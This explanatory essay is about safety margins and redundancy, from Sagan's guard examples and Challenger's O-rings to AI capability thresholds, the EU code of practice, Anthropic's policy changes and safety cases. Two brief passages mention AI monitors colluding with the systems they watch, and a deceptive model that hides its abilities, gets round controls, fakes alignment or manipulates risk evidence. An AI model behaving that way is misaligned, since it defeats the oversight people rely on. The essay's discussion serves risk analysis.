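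Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, illustrates common failures with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Suppose that any single engine can keep the aircraft flying, that each has a 1 percent chance of stopping, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fatal fire. (These figures are only for illustration.)

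| Engines | All stop | Fatal fire | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 0.0031% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.004% | 0.0040% |

The fourth engine makes the aircraft more dangerous, and an extra guard can do the same to a nuclear site, since each new recruit might be working for the attackers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. The figure shows that guards can be a serious threat, though not that they are less honest than other staff, who may be fewer or have less access. AI systems that monitor other AI systems pose the same problem if they can collude.

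People may also do less when they know that somebody else is on duty. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two American fighter pilots who shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The pilots were supposed to identify the helicopters independently, but the second pilot could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

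Sagan calls it overcompensation when people offset added protection by taking more risks. If a higher dike halves the chance of a flood but leads people to build twice as many houses behind it, the expected damage stays the same.

Several researchers thought Sagan had overstated the danger. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance but showed how much the result depends on assumptions. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried other patterns, and the table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

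| What each extra guard does to every guard's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off 15 percentage points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% |
| Reduces it by 15% of its current value | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Reduces it by 5% of its current value | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Raises it by a fifth, from a start of 10% | 10% | 23% | 53% | 82% |

Bunn doubted that a force of six guards would ever be useless, because many sites around the world employ far more. He also gave reasons why a larger force might be more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might persuade them to stay and fight. With more guards, a site can also require that nobody perform a critical task alone. A single traitor could be disastrous in a force of five but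 might make little difference in a force of 20.

No public data showed which pattern was right. Bunn proposed collecting data from mock attacks, in which both sides carry harmless weapons. But guards usually know when these tests are happening, so they may shirk less than on an ordinary night.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy had little relevance to the problem. As Ghaffarzadegan summarises his argument, one guard can't necessarily do the whole job, so a second guard is not a spare in the way a second engine is. This is a reasonable objection to the engine comparison, but insiders are still a danger.

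Ghaffarzadegan turned Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation. When insiders could infiltrate the guard force, security rose at first as managers hired guards, then fell before it reached the desired level, and managers responded by hiring still more. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation used assumed relationships rather than records from real sites, and it kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their numbers grew. Its most useful lesson may be that a site that hires more guards also needs more people to vet and supervise them.

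### The "safety factor of three" on Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of its solid-fuel rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and the second was supposed to hold if the first failed.

The second ring was a poor backup because one movement of the joint could loosen both seals. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure instead of closing as the designers had predicted. NASA still classed the seal as redundant in 1980, although it admitted in the same document that the second ring might not work above about 40 percent of the maximum expected pressure. NASA withdrew that classification in December 1982 but kept flying the shuttle.

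The rocket's manufacturer, Thiokol, had originally planned two *different* kinds of seal. It expected these to provide better redundancy because they depended on different manufacturing tolerances and behaved differently during assembly. With NASA's agreement, it then switched to two seals of the same kind, partly because they made the rocket easier to assemble. (The original design had its own problems, so it might not have prevented the accident.)

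NASA officials also believed they had a safety margin. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials divided the second depth by the first and claimed "a safety factor of three".

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, rejected this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He wrote that if a bridge is built to carry three times its expected load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, there was no safety factor. The design has failed even though the bridge has not collapsed. He pointed out that the shuttle's designers had not meant the O-rings to erode. Any erosion showed that something was happening that they did not understand, so they could not know that the next flight would erode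 the rings less than three times as much.

Officials had a model of erosion, but its formula came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Some of those data points showed twice the erosion the curve predicted. If the next flight also had twice the predicted erosion, gas could eat through two-thirds of the radius, reducing the supposed safety factor of three to 1.5. That would leave little room for other uncertainties, such as the strength of the gas jet.

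The space shuttle's successful flights were real but weak evidence of its safety. Before Challenger's last flight, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. With a 1 percent chance of disaster on each flight, they would still have had a 79 percent chance of that record. NASA's management put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while some of its engineers put it near 1 in 100, and the 24 flights gave little reason to favor one estimate over the other.

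Feynman found a similar loss of margin in the shuttle's main engines. NASA's original rule required sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Halving that time would have given a limit of about 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. It also argued that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

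Hansson values safety factors partly because they protect against failures that nobody has foreseen. Feynman's criticism is compatible with this view. A margin that engineers build in beforehand can absorb a surprise, but the surprise uses up some of that margin, and they can't tell how much is left until they understand the cause.

Feynman thought much better of the shuttle's computers. Four identical machines checked each other, and a fifth, independent machine could control the descent if more than two of them failed. The four ran the same algorithm, so comparing their results could reveal a broken machine but not a mistake in the algorithm. A separate NASA team also tested the software as a suspicious customer would.

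### The climb to Armageddon

A safety measure can also allow the danger itself to grow. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make this argument about AI in *AI Safety* (2024), using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for some chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her fall now, when she would break only a few bones.

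Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen eventually. They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

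If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is wrong. They do not extend the argument to precautions such as sterilising a scalpel, which does not make scalpels more dangerous over time.

The claim that safety measures let AI become more powerful fits some techniques better than others. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF makes AI models more useful as well as safer, which gives companies a commercial reason to adopt it, so the claim fits RLHF. A technique with a high safety tax, such as Scientist AI, would be more likely to slow the growth of AI's power.

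Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic reply that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, that the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is very powerful. They illustrate this with Superman and Lex Luthor, who both grow stronger over time. Even if Superman is usually ahead, a short period when he is behind is enough for disaster, and the disaster is worse if that period comes later.

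Others propose mitigation, which is like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, but they argue that damage is harder to undo than to cause and that mitigation could also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could grab them while falling.

A third group, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, look beyond the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack much worse, because the town is then the first place destroyed. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but doubt that AI is similar, because an early disaster might prevent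 a later one.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that failure is certain. Failure is not certain if the yearly risk falls fast enough, and people could also stop the climb. Suppose that without a safety measure the first failure happens with probability $p$ and does damage $D$, and that with the measure these become $p'$ and $D'$. Counting only the first failure, the measure is harmful if

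$$p'D' > pD.$$

When failure is certain with or without the measure, only the size of the damage matters, and the argument holds. But if the measure reduces the chance of failure from 100 to 60 percent, it increases the expected damage only if the damage from a failure rises by more than two-thirds.

For AI, the damage could rise by much more than that. Suppose that without safeguards AI soon kills 10 million people, and that with them it either never fails or kills all 8 billion. Counting only deaths from the first failure, the safeguards reduce expected deaths only if they bring the chance of extinction below 0.125 percent. The case for them must therefore show that they make extinction unlikely enough, not just avoidable.

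This comparison assumes that the early disaster ends the development of dangerous AI. Suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that it does, and that otherwise developers carry on until AI kills everyone. Leaving out the safeguards then leads to about 4 billion deaths on average, and the safeguards are worthwhile if they bring the chance of extinction below about 50 percent. Cappelen and colleagues argue that if there are repeated climbs, the same reasoning applies to each one. That may be true of a climber who starts from the ground each time, but AI developers would keep most of their knowledge after a disaster and could resume from near where they left off.

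The harm from extinction also has a limit, at least when measured by the number of people killed. According to a footnote in the paper, if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until a fall might be fatal. Once AI can kill everyone, a safety measure can't add to the death toll, but it might still delay or prevent the catastrophe.

The argument does not count against halting AI development, because a halt would stop AI systems from becoming more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. The argument most weakens the hope that companies can safely keep building more powerful systems as long as they add more safeguards.

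### More safeguards or different ones

These problems weaken the case for safety margins if that means adding as many safeguards as people can afford, but not Hansson's case for *independent* barriers. Independence is also why Dung and Mai recommend different techniques, and Thiokol's engineers had a similar reason for planning two different seals.

People who ask for a minimum also have to allow for shared causes of failure. Suppose the highest risk they will accept is 0.05 percent, and each available layer fails 1 percent of the time, with a tenth of those failures shared by all the layers. No number of these layers would be enough, because the risk never falls below 0.1 percent. Any minimal sufficient set would have to include a different kind of safeguard.

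Advocates of risk reduction see shared causes of failure as another reason to judge each safeguard alongside those already in place. If the coastal district has two electric pumps on one power cable, a third electric pump would add little protection. A diesel pump could add much more, even if it broke down more often, but the district would have to store fuel and find someone to repair it.

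## Thresholds and margins in AI safety rules today

AI companies and regulators have written rules for catastrophic risk without settling how much remaining risk is acceptable. Most of these rules rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has to strengthen its safeguards.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and found that nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development (cited in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

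### Limits on ability and limits on harm

Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator sets this limit, and manufacturers have to meet it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts such limits with those used by AI companies, which treat a model's abilities as a proxy for risk.

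Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the ability to help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus. When a model reaches that level, the developer adds filters and guards the model more closely against theft. But the threshold doesn't specify the probability of an attack, with or without the filters. That probability depends on how many people would try, whether they could get laboratory equipment and how often the filters fail. If the number of would-be attackers doubled, the risk would roughly double, but the model's position relative to the threshold would not change.

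A capability threshold alone sets neither a minimum level of protection nor a safety margin, because it determines only when the set of safeguards $S$ has to change. Judging whether the new set is enough requires a limit on probability, $\varepsilon$.

Developers have good reason to use capability thresholds, because they can test for them. Nobody can test whether a model has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers estimate small probabilities by tracing a meltdown back through the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method works when analysts can list the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI model can fail in too many ways to list, and its errors can be hard to spot. The researchers held a workshop with 22 experts and report that the field has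 no consensus on the best method.

The two kinds of target can be used together. A regulator could choose an acceptable probability of harm, analysts could estimate the level of ability at which a model would exceed it, and testers could check whether a model has reached that level. Ziosi and colleagues cite several proposals of this type. The analysts' estimate could be wrong, so the resulting threshold would need a margin.

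A threshold can also be precise without giving a probability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for AI that automates research. For AI research, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also count a doubling in the pace of AI progress if automation was a plausible cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain ($9 \times 9 = 81$). Anthropic can check for these changes, but the threshold doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe would be once it was crossed.

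### Marginal risk

Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in some baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that this is usually the right measure when AI worsens an existing danger. For example, criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, so blaming a new model for every cyberattack would overstate its risk. The paper adds that developers should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

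The measure depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline includes the latest models, it rises with every release.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, and a rule lets developers release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available. If 20 models each add the full amount, the chance reaches 3 percent, even though every developer obeyed the rule. A fixed ceiling of 1.5 percent would have stopped the sixth model. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone noticing.

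Comparing a model with competitors' *future* models creates another problem. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each may expect the other to release and reason that criminals would then have a dangerous model anyway, so its own release would add little risk. If both companies release for this reason, the risk is higher than if both had waited. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that developers could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do the same.

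The AI rule in the example let risk rise because it allowed every model to add a little. Other relative standards can prevent this. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the state of the art. A new railway signalling system has to be at least as safe as the best current one, so each improvement becomes the standard for the next system.

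The natural baseline for the risk of extinction caused by an AI system acting on its own goals is a world without such systems, where that risk is zero. Against this baseline, marginal risk equals total risk. The two differ only if a developer includes other companies' dangerous models in the baseline.

### The margin in the EU's code of practice

The European Union explicitly asks for a safety margin. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. (MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training above a tenth of that amount.) The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to comply, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models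 would exceed the threshold within a few years.

A developer that signs the code has to do the following:

1. Define measurable risk tiers for each serious risk, based on what models can do. At least one tier has to be higher than the current model has reached.
2. Explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
3. Include a safety margin in that decision.
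4. Go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable.

If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become unacceptable soon, the developer has to act before proceeding. It may have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict the model, or withdraw it from sale.

The margin has to allow for uncertainty about the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The drafters' examples include a model improving after the assessment, testers failing to bring out its full abilities, and users finding ways round its safeguards. The list resembles the first three reasons for safety factors that Hansson summarised: unexpected loads, weak materials and imperfect theories.

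The code gives no size for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate". A developer could work one out from its own records. Suppose a tier begins where a model scores 60 percent on a test of hacking ability. The developer expects later improvements to add 5 points before the next assessment, and its past tests have understated models' scores by up to 8 points. It should then act as if a model has reached the tier once it scores

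$$60 - 5 - 8 = 47 \text{ percent}.$$

That margin covers two of the three uncertainties but not the chance that the safeguards fail, which the developer would have to estimate separately. It is also expressed in test points, and nobody knows how much a 13-point margin lowers the probability of a catastrophe.

The developer also chooses the limit to which it adds the margin. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, so that they can't loosen the standard when a release is due. This constrains developers, though they may revise their frameworks if they record and explain the changes.

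A safety margin adds little safety if the limit it is applied to is loose. Suppose one company accepts a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and applies a safety factor of 5, so it aims for 1 in 500. If another company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance and applies no safety factor, its target is still safer.

The code's reporting rules could expose such differences, at least to regulators. Before selling a model, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. (The full report may sometimes follow up to 15 business days later, provided this part is on time.) Regulators could then compare companies' margins with one another, even though they have no official figure to measure them against.

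### How the companies' frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored what twelve companies had promised in their published frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

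They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts. Outsiders can't see this implied tolerance or notice if it rises.

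In the method they recommend, a company starts with its risk tolerance and uses a risk model to set pairs of conditions. If an AI model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, then its safeguards must reach a certain score on a test of their effectiveness. The company should set both scores with a safety margin, and pause if it cannot meet the second condition. Without a risk tolerance, nobody can tell whether the required safeguards are enough.

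Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company that manages risk well but publishes little about it could therefore score poorly. The standard came from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the Stelling paper. Other experts might weight the criteria differently, but that would not change the result on risk tolerance much, since no company did well on it.

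The law may not encourage companies to make clearer promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor could check a promise to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000 much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### Buffers before a threshold

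Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulators' documents call for. The thresholds for cyberattacks illustrate this. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use, which the following table puts more simply. (A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it.)

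| Framework | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" level | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" level | With tools, the model develops zero-day exploits of every severity against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
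| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with major attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None |

None of this wording includes a buffer, which would have the company start to act before a model reaches the threshold. A company can still create one in practice, for example by testing early or by treating a borderline result as reaching the threshold.

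OpenAI's High level may also serve as a warning that the Critical level is approaching. Whether it comes early enough depends on the speed of progress. If the safeguards for the Critical level take a year to build and models get from High to Critical in six months, then safeguards started at High will be finished six months after models reach Critical.

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm that results, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues therefore expect that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even though the two thresholds describe roughly the same danger. They also note that Anthropic's 2025 policy described a cyber threshold but put off setting it, and that the 2026 policy dropped the category.

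Anthropic's current policy builds some caution into its thresholds. The threshold for misaligned AI applies once it is plausible that AI systems could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. This works like a safety margin because the company has to respond before it has proof. For automated research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards. These would provide a buffer, but the company has not yet set any.

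### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues fear that these differences will lead to a race to the bottom. If one company adopts a weaker threshold, or one that outsiders can't check, it can release models sooner while claiming to be as safe as its competitors. This puts pressure on the others to do the same. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company would have to meet and that independent auditors could measure. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

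For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would base the floor on expected harm. For each type of attack, the yearly expected harm is

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the figure with AI minus the figure without it, added up over all types of attack.

Many attacks succeed only if every one of several steps succeeds, so $P$ is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier steps have worked. If AI raises each chance to 70 percent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from

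$$0.5^4 \approx 6\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.7^4 \approx 24\%.$$

A test of any single step would show a modest improvement, but the whole attack would become almost four times as likely to succeed.

Suppose also that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI and 1,500 with it, and that each success costs $2 million. The expected harm rises from $125 million to about $720 million, so AI adds $595 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for how widely the model is available. If the factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, it might be 0.2 for trusted users only, which would lower the added harm to $119 million, and 2 if anyone can download the model, which would raise it to $1.19 billion.

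These inputs are invented to show the method. With a floor at $1 billion a year, the company could offer the model through its servers with its existing safeguards, but would need stronger ones before letting people download it. A threshold based only on the model's ability would treat the two releases alike.

The method needs better evidence than anyone has. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion. A 0.2 percent increase in cybercrime caused by AI would add $1 billion in losses based on the $500 billion estimate, but $33 million based on the FBI figure. The researchers use the FBI figure only as a lower bound, and describe their inputs for attack volumes and success rates as illustrative.

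For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and proposed a floor based on the pace of progress. Analysts would measure AI progress, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. All three companies' existing thresholds for automated research fit this approach. Its weakness is that analysts can see a break in the trend only after progress has sped up, which leaves little time to respond.

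A legal minimum could raise the standards of the least careful companies, much as a minimum payment raises what some credit card holders pay. But competition could lead other companies to lower their standards to that minimum, because a rival can save money by skipping any safeguards beyond it.

### Anthropic and the pause

Anthropic's own policy changed because of competition. The company published it in September 2023. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains how the original version worked. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, and promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached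 the next level. (GovAI is a research centre for AI governance.)

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version that dropped this approach. The policy now has two lists of measures. The first contains the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally, though it has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

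Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the rest carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

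Whether this argument works depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose the other developers create a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If a careful company continues, its own models add 1 percentage point, but its research makes everyone safer and removes 2 points. Continuing lowers the risk to 9 percent, so it is safer than pausing. If the research removes only half a point, continuing raises the risk to 10.5 percent, and pausing is safer. The company making this estimate earns money by continuing, so outsiders have reason to check its figures.

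Some objections to this reasoning predate the new policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned about companies that excuse their own recklessness by pointing to that of others. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards. An unconditional pledge also has the advantage that outsiders can tell when a company breaks it, which is much harder with a promise to weigh risks against benefits.

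In Anthropic's defence, the old pledge was less firm than it sounded. The company could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The new policy adds public reports on the overall level of risk, reviewed by outside experts. It also describes more honestly what Anthropic will do under pressure, so a government that had relied on a voluntary pause now knows that it needs a law.

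The old policy had a sufficiency target, as defined earlier, because Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models below a limit, though it never put a number on that limit. Its plans for itself now resemble risk reduction, and the sufficiency target is now in the list for the whole industry. Anthropic lists later revisions on 2 April, 29 April and 26 May, and the July version followed.

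Economic models give some idea of when companies will slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. A disaster would hurt both. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms can keep racing forever. If it is high, they do not, but hiding their capabilities from each other makes it harder to hold back. This gives some support to the kind of common measurements that Anterola and colleagues want, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can see that its rival has done so.

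### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not cause particular kinds of catastrophe. The recommendations do not list exact tests or safeguards, because the company thinks it is too early to specify them. Such an argument is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as aerospace and car-making have adopted them.

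Safety cases for AI usually rely on one or more of three arguments, according to Stelling and colleagues:

- Inability: the model lacks the ability to cause the harm.
- Control: the model might be able to cause the harm, but the safeguards would prevent it.
- Alignment: the model is unlikely to try.

The inability argument gets weaker as models improve, so developers will increasingly need the other two. Combining the arguments resembles the redundancy that Giddings and Mangano built into their safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. But a model that deceives its testers could make all three fail together by hiding its abilities, finding ways round the controls and pretending to be aligned. Many alignment techniques might also fail together. Anthropic's policy raises a similar concern that AI systems doing much of the research behind a risk assessment might have manipulated the evidence.

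A safety case that claims a very low risk also needs Ord and colleagues' correction for the chance that its argument is wrong, especially in a field with no agreed way of estimating risk.

Specialists in traditional safety engineering think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because the test flights did not crash. A safety case for an AI model should likewise begin before training, for example with decisions about what dangerous material to leave out of the training data, and continue until the developer retires the model.

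They also found gaps in the reasoning. In one example, researchers claimed that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but cited only test results and did not explain why those results established the claim. A badly done safety case becomes what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that developers will set out to build an argument when they should be collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

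In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a rule would partly address the complaint about finished models, because a developer would have to make its argument while it could still change or stop the training. The argument is also harder to make at that stage, because developers can test a partly trained model but have to predict what it will be able to do by the end of the run. They therefore need a margin for surprises during training.

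Someone would also have to decide how strong the argument must be. Anthropic notes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge whether each argument is adequate. Without a stated limit on the remaining risk, a judge would have to choose one for each case, at least implicitly. Two judges could agree that the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000 and still disagree about whether the training run should continue.
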